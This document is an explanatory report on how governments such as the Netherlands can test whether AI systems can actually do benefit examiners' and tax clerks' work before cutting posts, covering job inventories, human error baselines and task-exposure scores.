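# Testing whether an AI system can do a public-sector job before it replaces the workers

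## Why governments need a test before replacing staff with AI

Several governments plan to employ fewer people because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over part of the work. Whether they can do so in a particular office depends on whether the system can handle the cases its benefit examiners or tax clerks actually get, well enough that the office needs fewer of them. An agency can test much of this before anyone leaves by describing the job, trying the system on real cases, running it alongside the staff for a while and counting the hours it saves.

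### The Dutch and New Zealand plans

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut about 25,000 of the roughly 160,000 full-time jobs in central government. It wants to save €900 million in 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible, presented the plan to parliament in *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (Dutch government, 2026), a progress letter on making government more effective. Police and defence are among the exempt areas. *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the cabinet will not publish its goals and savings plans for AI until the first quarter of 2027. Departments will therefore learn what AI is supposed to do for them in the same year the first savings are due.

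*Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* (Monterie, 2026), a summary of the letter in the IT magazine Computable, describes chatbots and other AI applications taking over administrative steps and contact with citizens on a large scale, around the clock. Van der Burg also warned that AI is no miracle cure. Earlier digitisation projects often left the state with more staff, extra tasks and rising costs for outside IT workers.

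*Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, reports that van der Burg cited non-binding parliamentary motions calling for 20% more government productivity through AI. If 160,000 officials each produced 20% more, about 133,000 of them could do the present work, nearly 27,000 fewer. That is close to the 25,000 in the plan, perhaps by coincidence. But the 20% is what members of parliament want, and nobody has measured it. The letter also allows for cuts of 45% or 60% in parts of the ministries, inspectorates and implementing agencies (the bodies that collect taxes, pay benefits and so on). Unless it drops some of its work, a department that loses 45% of its staff needs 82% more output from everyone who stays, and one that loses 60% needs 150% more.

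The minister, Van der Burg, admits that efficiency will not cover all the reductions and that the government will have to choose what to do less of or not at all, according to Darroch (2026), *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*. He expects the big gain to come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions, according to a news agency report in Dagblad010, *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). The cabinet has promised to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year. It also wants fewer advisory councils and committees (there are 28 permanent councils and about 150 committees) and far fewer policy evaluations than the present 400 or so a year. Its other plans include one desk for every two employees, the sale of surplus buildings, standard IT systems and joint purchasing. Van der Burg also hopes to use AI in purchasing, but most of these measures do not need AI.

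So an unknown share of the 25,000 has nothing to do with AI. A department could reach its target by abolishing a rule, even if its chatbot fails, so anyone who later wants to learn from the Dutch case cannot treat a met target as evidence of what AI can do.

Parliament is still trying to get details of the staff cuts. On 5 November, Moorman, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *De Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid*, asked the education ministers whether their ministry's staff budget would fall by 30%, as NRC had reported. Letschert and Tielen (2026), in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Moorman, Abdi, Tseggai, Westerveld en Mohandis*, replied on 30 November that they needed until 17 December at the latest to answer. The opposition member Mohammed Mohandis asked van der Burg in a parliamentary debate what the government would stop doing if it had fewer officials, Dagblad010 reported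 on 2 December (*Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk*, 2026).

In May 2026, six months before a general election, New Zealand's government set a similar target of cutting about 8,700 posts by mid-2029. That is fewer posts, but the schedule is about three years rather than nine, which leaves less time to test a system before the posts are cut.

### Acting now or testing first

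One reason to move quickly is that government workforces have grown. The Netherlands had 160,000 officials at the end of 2025, 41% more than in 2018, although successive cabinets had promised to cut the number. (The news agency ANP counts just over 168,000 for 2025, perhaps because one figure counts people and the other full-time posts.) Britain's civil service has grown by more than a third in a decade. The Dutch budget deficit is one of the smallest in the European Union, so the pressure there comes more from the long-term outlook than from an emergency. Another reason, Van der Burg told van Trigt (2026) in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, is that the state competes for scarce workers with every other organisation that is hiring.

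AI systems improve from month to month, so a department that spends two years perfecting a trial may end up with precise results for a system that is no longer sold. A long trial also delays any benefit to the public. If a system could free a tenth of an office's 160,000 hours of work a year, each year without it would lose 16,000 hours that staff could have spent on people waiting for a decision. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, argued in 2024 that AI could save public employees a fifth of their time, and that governments could determine how soon.

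Critics mostly object to the order of events. In NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen*, Tom Lash, who covers government for the news site De Correspondent, complained that the cabinet cuts budgets first and looks for efficiencies afterwards. Past plans support his complaint. *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop, quotes the newspaper de Volkskrant on why earlier cuts failed. Ministries find it hard to shrink themselves, and parliament asks ministers to do more far more often than it asks them to do less. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, similarly says in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) that more hiring followed the previous cuts. The tax office and the employment benefits agency UWV, both likely to face cuts this time, are already short of staff.

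These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for speed does not require an agency to remove posts before it has measured anything, and van der Burg also told van Trigt that the government must invest before it can save. Fast improvement is a reason to build a test that the agency can repeat cheaply, since a system that fails in spring may pass in autumn. An experienced examiner who left in spring has probably found another job by then. The drawback of testing first is that savings arrive later than the budget assumes. That delay matters to a finance ministry that has already booked €900 million for 2027, and it is the best reason to start testing now.

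### What "AI can do the job" means

The sentence treats several different units of work as one. A *task* is the smallest piece of work with its own result, such as checking a claimant's income. A *process* is a chain of tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. If the income check is wrong, the calculation and the decision letter will be wrong too. A *job* is everything one post-holder is responsible for, usually parts of several processes plus a good deal of work that belongs to none of them, such as training a new colleague or dealing with an angry caller.

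*Exposure* is a looser term. Economists give occupations a task-exposure score, usually from 0 to 1, which estimates how much of the work AI could speed up or perform. The score doesn't separate these two effects, though the distinction between them matters most for staffing. With *substitution*, the system does work that staff did before, so the office needs fewer staff hours. With *assistance*, staff still do the work but use the system to do it faster or better. The Straits Times reports a clear case of assistance in France, where a conversational assistant for public employees cut the time they spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16% in a ten-month trial. An official who writes for ten hours a week would save a little over an hour. Across a large ministry, these savings might let a manager leave a few vacancies unfilled, but they don't make any single post unnecessary.

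An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases and forms, whereas a plain chatbot only produces an answer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. A good benchmark score is evidence of how well a system does the tasks in the benchmark, but it doesn't establish how well the system would handle the claims in a given office.

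A hypothetical benefits office illustrates the gap between a task and a job. Each year, its 100 examiners work 1,600 hours each, or 160,000 hours in total, and decide 200,000 claims. Of these, 160,000 are routine and take half an hour each, while the other 40,000 are complex and take an hour and a half each. The examiners spend the remaining 20,000 hours on other duties, including ordinary corrections.

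Suppose that a complex claim consists of ten tasks and that an AI system can do nine of them, including reading the form, confirming identity, looking up earnings and drafting the letter. The tenth is to decide whether two people at one address live as a couple, which requires an examiner to read the file, ring the claimant and weigh answers that do not quite agree. If the tenth task takes an hour of the average 90 minutes per claim, the system does 90% of the tasks but only a third of the work. It saves 20,000 of the 60,000 hours spent on complex claims, less the time needed to check its output. The system still cannot do the job, because the decision on each of the 40,000 claims depends on the tenth task and needs an examiner who knows the rules.

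If the tenth task instead took five minutes, the same 90% would free most of the hours. The agency has to measure time because it cannot work out the hours freed from the share of tasks alone.

### How public work differs

Someone with a disability claim cannot take it to a rival benefits agency, so an agency that gives bad service does not see its revenue fall, as a shop with a bad chatbot would. Its errors surface months later, if at all, as complaints and appeals from people who have the time and confidence to make them. The agency therefore has to look for errors itself. It also needs to know how often its present staff get things wrong, so that it can compare the AI system with them.

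A public agency's decisions must follow the law, and the agency must be able to explain them to the people they affect. If a benefits office correctly refuses a claim but gives a wrong reason or none, the decision is still defective because the claimant cannot tell what to contest. A test that scores only outcomes would miss this defect.

Errors also affect people who may have no savings to fall back on. If a system wrongly refused 1% of the 160,000 routine claims at the invented office, 1,600 claimants a year would lose income that the law grants them, and some would miss the rent. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how many of those mistakes examiners make today, how quickly the office corrects them, and whether they fall mostly on one group, such as people with irregular earnings.

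AI can also increase the number of requests a government receives, because complaining is often free and AI has made it nearly effortless. An August 2026 study by Chris Schmitz of Berlin's Hertie School and colleagues, described in The Straits Times, documented 84 instances in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", their term for a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests that people produce with AI. A company could respond by raising its prices, but the researchers warn that fees, the quickest remedy for a government, may shut out people with genuine claims. An agency that plans its staffing around last year's caseload could find that AI has reduced the hours per case but increased the number of cases.

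Some limits on government AI are political choices that a test cannot settle, so politicians should set them before an agency pays for a trial. France's government, according to The Straits Times, has ruled out any AI that would take civil servants' places or make people's dealings with the state less human. In the Dutch debate, Mohandis was open to AI that lightens officials' workload so long as people keep their contact with the government, a condition that is hard to reconcile with a plan to hand much of that contact to chatbots. Politicians should also decide before a trial which suppliers are acceptable. The Dutch cabinet wants Dutch and European suppliers where possible, so its agencies ought to test the systems they would be allowed to buy, which may not be the strongest on the market.

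### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. The agency first writes down exactly what the system is supposed to do and describes the job in tasks, cases and hours, because nobody can test a promise of "more productivity". It then looks at task-exposure scores and at the evidence on whether jobs with high scores have disappeared. This takes little more than reading and helps the agency pick the roles that deserve a closer look. Published tests of AI agents then give a rough idea of how reliable current systems are on comparable work.

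The agency then tests the system on its own past cases for which it has established the right answer. If the results are good enough, it runs the system on live cases while staff still make every decision that takes effect. Only after this trial can it estimate how many hours of staff time the system would save and how many posts that represents, allowing time for checking, corrections and the cases that the system passes back. Before deciding about posts, the agency should look at what happened to organisations whose systems fell short or whose staff left before the system was ready. It should then make any cuts preferably in steps small enough to undo.

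## Stating the claim and describing the job

In spring 2025 the magazine Wired reported a claim that AI agents could free at least 70,000 full-time posts in the US federal government within a year. The number came from a message that a technology entrepreneur posted in a chat group of former employees of the software company Palantir, to recruit engineers who would deploy agents in federal agencies. The entrepreneur wrote that more than 300 roles had "almost full-process standardization", which seems to mean that nearly every step in them follows a fixed routine. The message didn't list the roles or explain how they were counted.

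So the 70,000 figure rested on somebody's impression of how standardised the work was. It is also unclear what would have counted as success, because the stated aim was to free people for "higher-impact work", which need not remove any posts. If all 70,000 were still on the payroll a year later, the entrepreneur could have said they were now doing more useful work.

Axios' *AI will chip away at 130,000 federal jobs in the next decade* (2019) has a similar weakness. It includes 20,000 tax examiners and agents among the jobs that AI would probably automate "at least partially", a phrase that would cover an examiner whose software fills in one box on a form. Samantha Shorey's *AI and Government Workers* (2025), written for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes a bolder claim. The congressman Rich McCormick defended the dismissal of 1,200 workers at the Centers for Disease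 Control and Prevention on the ground that AI duplicated their jobs. His claim would be easy to check if someone named the system and gave it a week of the workers' tasks.

### A claim that can fail

For the invented benefits office, a claim worth testing might read:

> In 2028, version 2.1 of the supplier's claims agent will decide, without examiners' help, 70% of the routine claims that benefit examiners decide now. Its error rate will be at most one percentage point higher than examiners' current error rate on such claims. The office will need no more than 120,000 staff hours for all its work, assuming 200,000 claims in the present mix.

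Seventy percent of the routine claims is 112,000 claims, which take examiners 56,000 hours a year. If the agent decided all of them and caused no extra work, the office would need 104,000 hours instead of 160,000. The limit of 120,000 leaves another 16,000 hours for work the agent creates, such as checking its decisions, correcting them and sorting out claims it abandoned halfway. The 120,000 hours are the *residual work*, meaning everything left for staff after automation. At 1,600 hours per examiner, this would occupy 75 examiners, so the supplier is in effect promising that the office could manage with 25 fewer. The supplier's claim fails if the agent decides only 60% of the routine claims, makes too many mistakes, or leaves the office needing 130,000 hours.

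The version matters because suppliers change the AI model behind a product, sometimes without changing the product's name. The agency's part changes too, since an agent works from a set of instructions, the current benefit rules and whatever databases the IT department has connected. The office should write all this down at the start and treat any later version as a new claim that needs a new test. These steps, along with a fixed date, keep the supplier from answering every bad result by pointing to next month's release.

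The share of cases needs more care than it usually gets. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) is about the reviews companies carry out before they buy or build software, but its advice also applies to benefits. The buyer should declare the population of cases in advance, including difficult ones and those with missing evidence, because dropping cases after the system has failed on them changes the task. The buyer should also define where the work starts and ends. Deciding on a complete file is different work from getting the file complete, and at the benefits office a claim ought to count from the day it arrives, even if the payslips are missing.

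A "case" should also mean the whole case, not one step in it. Canale tested three AI models on 300 invented projects, each requiring a series of reviews (legal, security, purchasing and so on). The best of the three, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 95% of single reviews right but only 77% of complete series. A supplier would naturally advertise the 95%. The experiment didn't measure staff hours, so neither figure shows how many people a company could do without.

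The one-point allowance for errors, which statisticians call a *non-inferiority margin*, is only an example. An office could set it at zero, or insist that the agent do better than its staff. Separate limits for wrong refusals and overpayments make sense, because with a single limit the agent could make up for extra wrong refusals by overpaying fewer people.

The limit on staff hours has to cover everyone, including any new staff who look after the system. If the agent saves examiners' time by sending confused claimants to a phone line, it has only shifted work to the staff who answer the phones.

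The statement should include the number of claims because that number may change. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), the study of AI-driven surges by Schmitz and colleagues, mentions German social courts that largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The researchers caution that their method cannot establish how much of any surge AI caused. But if the benefits office received 55% more claims in the same mix, it would need 77,000 more hours at present speeds, nearly twice the 40,000 the supplier promises to save.

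### Building the job inventory

To judge such a claim, the office needs a list of the examiners' tasks and how long each one takes. The official job description is the easiest place to start, but it gives only part of this information. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 British civil service job adverts. That is an average of fewer than ten tasks per advert, with no information on how long each task takes.

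The same study gives a reason not to borrow a job description from elsewhere. Ledingham and colleagues had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. A role's profession and grade together explained only 4.0% of the variation in these estimates, while differences among the tasks within single roles accounted for 65.3%. The estimates come from models and are based on job adverts, which may not quite match the work recruits end up doing. Still, people with the same grade and profession can evidently do very different work, so the office has to describe what its own examiners do.

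*Time diaries* also record how long tasks take. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tried them on public sector workers in February 2024 and described the results in *Time use in the public sector, further analysis* (2024). The survey was one of two pilots that came out of the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, which sought information on what staff do and how long it takes them. Participants chose any two working days from eight possible dates. For each day they filled in a 24-hour online diary, with a main activity for every ten-minute period and up to five secondary activities in five-minute periods. They also rated the importance of some activities, said whether these took too long, and could list any they thought were not essential to their role.

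According to the diaries, workers spent 40% of their time on activities specific to their service, such as looking after patients or policing. They spent the other 60% on activities common to all services, including record-keeping, meetings, data analysis and project management. Frontline workers spent 66% of their time on service-specific activities, while everyone else spent 13%.

The secondary activities may be the most useful part of the design. People were doing more than one thing during 16% of their working time, and in about half of that time one of the activities was record-keeping. Suppose an examiner types up the file while talking to a claimant. If software writes the record instead, the call takes just as long and the office saves no time. A diary that allowed only one activity at a time would show those minutes as either typing or talking, and a planner could easily overestimate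 how much time the software would save.

The survey was a pilot, and an agency can learn from its limits. It covered eleven days in February, so it missed work done at the end of the tax year or in the summer holidays. Participants had either agreed to further research or volunteered through their employer, and they chose their own diary days, so very busy days may have gone unrecorded. The ONS reports a response rate of 40.1% of 4,774 people but only 1,513 respondents, which would be 32%. Civil Service World's *Which tasks do public servants spend too long on?* reports 1,915 responses, which matches the 40.1% rate, so perhaps about 400 people sent in diaries that were not good enough to use.

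The statisticians also did not adjust for working patterns, and they warn against adding up their daily averages into weekly or annual totals. The first ONS bulletin averages the time for each activity over only the people who did it, so an hour a day spent managing students is the average for those who manage students, not for everyone. These choices are reasonable for a national pilot, and some task-exposure scores are built on time-use data, but an agency that wants to cut posts needs annual hours. It should assign the diary days at random, spread them over the year and include the busy weeks.

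*Case logs* record how many cases of each kind come in, who handles them and how often a case returns. They also show the *case mix*, the shares of simple, complex and unusual cases in the real workload. A log usually shows when somebody opened and closed a case, which tells us more about waiting than about work. A claim that sits in a queue for three weeks may need half an hour of an examiner's attention. The diaries can supply the half hour and the log the number of claims, and for the invented office the two together give this picture:

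| Work | Cases a year | Share of cases | Hours per case | Hours a year | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 160,000 | 80% | 0.5 | 80,000 | 50% |
| Complex claims | 40,000 | 20% | 1.5 | 60,000 | 37.5% |
| Other duties | – | – | – | 20,000 | 12.5% |
| Total | 200,000 | 100% | – | 160,000 | 100% |

A supplier might truthfully advertise a system that handles 80% of the office's claims, and a manager with 100 examiners could take that to mean it would replace 80 of them. Even if the system handled every routine claim without errors or checking, it would free 80,000 hours, or 50 posts. The supplier promises to handle only 70% of routine claims. That is 56% of all claims and 35% of the hours, before subtracting the extra work.

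*Observation* is slower because someone sits beside a few examiners for several days and writes down what they do, including things they wouldn't think to put in a diary. One education worker told the ONS about repetitive tasks that people had to enter into two systems. An observer would see the double entry at once, and might conclude that connecting the systems would save more than an AI agent would.

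*Interviews with staff* come last because by then the interviewer knows what to ask. Examiners asked "What do you do all day?" tend to repeat the job description. It works better to pick a claim from the log that took six hours instead of one and a half and ask the examiner what happened. Staff will guess why they are being asked and may exaggerate how hard their work is, just as a manager with a savings target may understate it. The hours in the inventory should therefore add up to the hours the office pays for. If the examiners' accounts come to 190,000 hours and the payroll to 160,000, someone has counted some work twice, or people are working unpaid overtime.

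### The work that descriptions miss

Chasing documents is probably the largest item. A claimant sends two payslips instead of three, the landlord doesn't answer, and the examiner rings both. A prison worker told the ONS that better information from the police would have cut their main task "in half or less". In Canale's experiment, a rule-following program with no AI passed all 1,700 reviews when it received the rules and the facts in a structured form, so the decision may be easier than getting the right facts into the right fields.

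Examiners also calm people down. Callers who reach a person after a chatbot has failed them are already annoyed, as Shorey points out in the Roosevelt Institute report, so the remaining calls are harder than the old average. A worker who talks to a claimant also learns about circumstances that no form covers and needs them later for the decision. Shorey recounts a case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which Indiana replaced face-to-face eligibility interviews with online forms and a call centre. Denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. It is hard to say how much of that came from losing the interviews and how much from inexperienced call-centre staff, but the old caseworkers had plainly been doing more than collecting data.

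Examiners also notice when a rule produces wrong results. For example, a new question on the form might lead people with weekly wages to enter four weeks' pay as a month's pay. A good examiner who sees this mistake three times in a week tells the policy team. An AI agent might read each form correctly and still get the income wrong in every such claim until someone complained.

Helping colleagues hardly appears in anyone's log. A senior examiner may answer ten short questions a day from new staff, and the time shows up as slower work on her own claims. In the ONS survey, people rated 62% of the time they spent on staff management as very important, the highest share for any general activity, although many also thought it took too long. If an agent takes over the simple claims, beginners lose the work they used to learn on, and they may ask more questions about the rest.

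Each of these tasks belongs in the inventory, with an estimate of its hours and the name of whoever would do it once the post was gone. Some of this work is counted in the benefits office's 20,000 hours of other duties, but chasing documents and calming callers are mostly counted in the half hour or hour and a half that a claim takes. An agent that does only the visible part of a claim will leave that work undone.

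### Tasks that only an official may do

Some tasks must stay with a person, however well the system performs, because the law assigns them to an official. According to the Roosevelt Institute, New York's LOADinG Act forbids state agencies from introducing new automated decision-making systems in public assistance programmes. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, including when a national law allows such decisions and includes safeguards. Whether an AI system may refuse a benefit can therefore depend on the country and even on the benefit.

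The agency's lawyers should mark each task in the inventory as one the system may complete, one it may only prepare for an official to decide, or one it must leave alone. Canale distinguishes between proposing a decision and having the authority to make it effective, a distinction that also works for internal rules. For example, the US Social Security Administration requires one employee to start certain urgent payments and another to approve them. If an AI agent replaces the employee who starts the payment, the agency has to decide whether one human is enough.

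These marks affect the hours. If an official at the benefits office had to confirm each of the 112,000 claims that the agent decides, and took five minutes per claim, the work would take about 9,300 hours, more than half of the 16,000 the supplier has allowed for all the extra work. The official could confirm a claim in ten seconds without reading it, but then nobody would have made the decision that the law requires an official to make.

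### Measuring how well staff do the job now

The error limit in the supplier's claim refers to the examiners' current error rate, which the office may never have measured. The *human baseline* is the measured speed, cost and error rate of the staff who do the job now. To find the error rate, the office can draw a random sample of closed claims of each type and have two experienced examiners decide them again, without seeing the original decision or each other's. A third examiner decides any claim on which they disagree. How often the first two disagree is also worth recording, because it shows how far the rules lead to a single right answer.

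Employees of the Social Security Administration make critical payments by hand when, for instance, someone hasn't received a monthly benefit or has no money for food. In SSA OIG's *Accuracy of Critical Payments* (2026), auditors from the administration's Office of the Inspector General checked a random sample of 175 such payments from fiscal year 2023 and found that employees had made errors in 66. The auditors estimate that about 27,000 of the year's 70,980 critical payments, or 38%, had errors. With a sample of 175, that figure is rough, and the true share could easily be 32% or 44%.

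SSA OIG's press release *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026) covers only critical payments, which staff handle as exceptions when the regular monthly payment has gone wrong or cannot wait. The 38% is therefore no guide to Social Security payments in general. Only 20 of the 175 payments reviewed, about 11%, led to improper payments. Many of the other errors were incorrect records left by employees, which could still put a false total on the beneficiary's tax form. An AI system with errors in 20% of cases would seem more accurate than staff if compared with the 38% figure but less accurate if compared with the 11% figure, so the agency must settle what counts as an error before it compares them.

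The comparison must also use work from the same stage of the process for both the agent and the employees. Comparing an agent's unchecked work with employees' corrected work would be unfair to the agent, and the reverse would favor it. At Social Security, a second group of employees reviews every critical payment afterwards. In the sample, they caught 17 wrong amounts that field offices had paid out. But the reviewers also made mistakes when they adjusted 19 beneficiaries' records, and these were far more expensive, at about $74,000 compared with $5,300 for the field offices' mistakes.

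Perfection isn't a sensible standard for an AI system when nobody applies it to the staff. If Social Security demanded it, the agency would reject a system with errors in 10% of critical payments and keep its current process, which has errors in 38%. That would do little to protect the people waiting for the money. A system's errors can still be worse than the same number of human ones, because an examiner who misunderstands a rule gets her own claims wrong, while a system may get the whole office's wrong on the same day. That is a good reason to look at how serious the errors are and whom they affect, as well as how many there are.

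Speed needs the same treatment as errors. The Hill's *Improper Social Security payments surpass $1B amid 'record-breaking backlog'* describes another audit by the same office, which found that improper payments took 698 days on average to process. Staff can have been working on them for very little of that time. If a case sits in a queue for nearly all of the wait, an agent that halves the working time will barely shorten the wait unless it also shortens the queue. The office handling the claims should therefore record both the hours of work per claim and the days until the claimant gets an answer. To measure cost, it should divide what it spends on a type of claim, including corrections, by the number of claims it gets right.

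A baseline can also show why staff make mistakes, and the reasons may have little to do with the staff. In SSA OIG's report, the auditors could not determine the causes for certain, but they found national instructions so unclear that some regions had written their own. To adjust a record correctly after a critical payment, an employee had to consult more than six complex policies. The payment software gave no warning when an employee entered an amount that did not match the records, or when the beneficiary still owed money from an earlier overpayment. The auditors recommended adding such warnings and rewriting the instructions, and the administration agreed. Clearer instructions would probably help an AI agent too. An agency in this position should measure its staff again after making these changes, because almost any new system would look good against the old error rate.

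## What task-exposure scores measure

Describing a job with diaries, logs and interviews takes weeks, whereas researchers have already published task-exposure scores for nearly every occupation. A politician or consultant who says that AI could do 40% of a department's work may well have started from such a score. The arithmetic behind a score is simple, but it depends on ratings of each task, which an AI model now often supplies.

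### How researchers build a score

Most scores start from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks of 923 occupations, about 20 for each. Someone then has to rate every task. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods researchers have tried. In 2017 Frey and Osborne had AI specialists label a selection of whole occupations as automatable or not, then trained a computer model to label the rest. Other teams asked workers who knew the tasks, or measured how closely the wording of patents matched the task descriptions. Since 2023 researchers have often used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which is far cheaper than a panel of experts.

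The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by an OpenAI-led team (Eloundou et al.). Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without making the result worse. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that the human and AI ratings agreed on 66% of 2,087 work activities, so for about a third of them the rating depended on whether a person or an AI gave it.

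A task counts 1 if a general-purpose AI system could achieve the saving by itself. It counts ½ if the system would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if the saving is out of reach. The occupation's score is a weighted sum:

E = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ

Here b is a task's value (1, ½ or 0), s is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues based the weights on whether a task was core or supplementary to the occupation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses each task's share of working time instead, which suits a staffing question better.

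Suppose examiners at the invented benefits office spend 22% of their time on tasks that a chatbot could speed up directly, such as drafting letters. They spend another 38% on tasks that the chatbot could speed up only if it were connected to other systems, such as looking up earnings in the tax database. The remaining 40%, mostly interviews and difficult judgements, is not exposed. The score is 0.22 × 1 + 0.38 × ½ + 0.40 × 0 = 0.41.

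The ½ is a convention, and changing it changes the scores a lot. The examiners' score would be 0.60 if tasks that need a connection counted in full, and 0.22 if they counted as zero. Mouchel and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole American workforce, using the 2023 ratings each time. They found 5.5 million workers in occupations that score above 0.5 if these tasks count as zero, 36.2 million if they count half, and 74.1 million if they count in full.

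They argue that no data can settle the choice. That seems right for a national figure, since only some employers will build the connections. But a single agency can check whether its supplier's contract includes access to the tax database, so it can replace the ½ with 1 or 0 for each task.

### Scores based on what people use AI for

An *observed exposure* score starts from records of what people use AI for, not from judgements of what it could do. Massenkoff and McCrory built one for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by matching anonymised uses of Claude to the tasks in the American database. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, a task counts only if it appears at least 100 times and scored ½ or more in the 2023 ratings. It gets a value between ½ and 1, higher if people tend to hand the whole task to Claude and lower if they tend to work on it with Claude. Every other task gets 0.

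That second condition makes the new score depend on the old one, so a task that the 2023 raters thought was beyond AI scores 0 today, however many people use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match have a value above zero. A zero is hard to interpret because it could mean that AI can't do the task, that employers have been slow to adopt AI, or that the workers use another company's product.

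The records also depend on who the users are. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations. The paper also compares each occupation's share of AI use with its share of employment. None of the measures it examines shows a correlation above 0.33, where 1 would mean that the two shares rank occupations identically and 0 that they are unrelated.

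A benefits agency that blocks public chatbots on its computers would add nothing to these records, so its examiners might look safe from automation only because of that policy. The people in the records are still doing the work, and Yin and Ogut conclude that the data are a better measure of help for existing users than of the replacement of workers.

### Estimates for British public services

*Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, estimates that public sector workers spend about 41% of their time on activities that generative AI could support. This is the figure that British politicians tend to quote. The share is 49% in education and 33% in healthcare. For frontline workers it is 38%, compared with 46% for other workers.

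*Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) describes how researchers scored 91 activities from the ONS time diaries from 0 to 1, considering how complex each activity was, how much personal contact it involved and how much errors would matter. They then combined the scores with the time people spent on each activity. Real British diaries are a better basis than American task lists, although the weaknesses of the ONS pilot also affect the 41% figure.

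"Support" in the finding means assistance, and according to the report, AI is more likely to help staff than to replace them. The British government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, changed the finding to "up to 41% of tasks", though the researchers had measured time. It also states that teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day on lesson planning and that AI could support up to 75% of this. A teacher still has to read the plan and decide whether it suits the class, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that planning will soon take 25 minutes.

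An average of 0.41 can also describe very different kinds of work. AI might be able to take over 41% of the day completely and none of the rest, or it might help a little with everything. A manager would have much chance of removing posts only in the first case.

A year earlier, the Turing Institute had published a much higher percentage, based on a count of transactions between citizens and central government, such as applications. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 143 million of these transactions a year were complex but repetitive, and rated 84% of those highly automatable. Transactions that are easy to automate may take little staff time, so the 84% and the 41% can both be right.

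The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), published between the two, estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. The 40% figure isn't directly comparable with the Turing Institute's 41%, because it counts tasks rather than time and includes sensors and robots as well as software. If the exposed tasks take up about 40% of the day, saving a fifth of workers' time would remove only about half the time spent on those tasks.

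The think tank then left out savings in professions with severe staff shortages, such as nursing, which lowered its estimate from a fifth to a sixth. It equated that sixth with about a million workers, whose posts the government could choose to cut. This assumes that managers can combine small savings by millions of people into whole posts.

GPT-4 did most of the rating. It first classified each of the almost 20,000 tasks in the American database by features that might make it hard or easy to automate. It then used these classifications to choose a type of AI tool, estimate the time saved and judge whether the tool would be worth the cost. The linguist Emily Bender compared this to writing down the answers of a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, in 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. The institute replied in PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply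 ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) that it had first refined its instructions on about 200 tasks by comparing GPT-4's answers with experts' assessments, then applied the instructions to the remaining tasks.

The reply is partly right, since a check on 200 tasks is better than none. The Tony Blair Institute also compared its estimates with a study of real work, and its predicted savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project managers were close to the measured ones. But people in those consulting jobs write a great deal and rarely make decisions that affect whether someone can pay the rent, so the comparison is little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for benefit examiners.

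Card's objection in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* is probably better. A human expert who reads one line about a task, without knowing the office or the software, is also guessing, though much of the mockery assumed that experts would have given trustworthy answers. One task in the database, for example, is to compile and analyse data for environmental reports. Some form of AI probably does part of this already, and it is unclear what it would mean for AI to do the rest.

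To reflect real jobs more closely, British government analysts had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, extract 1.54 million tasks from 193,497 civil service job adverts and give each an exposure score from 0 to 1 (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Automation*). The adverts don't list how long each task takes, so the analysts assumed that the first task takes the most time and each later one takes 25% less than the one before.

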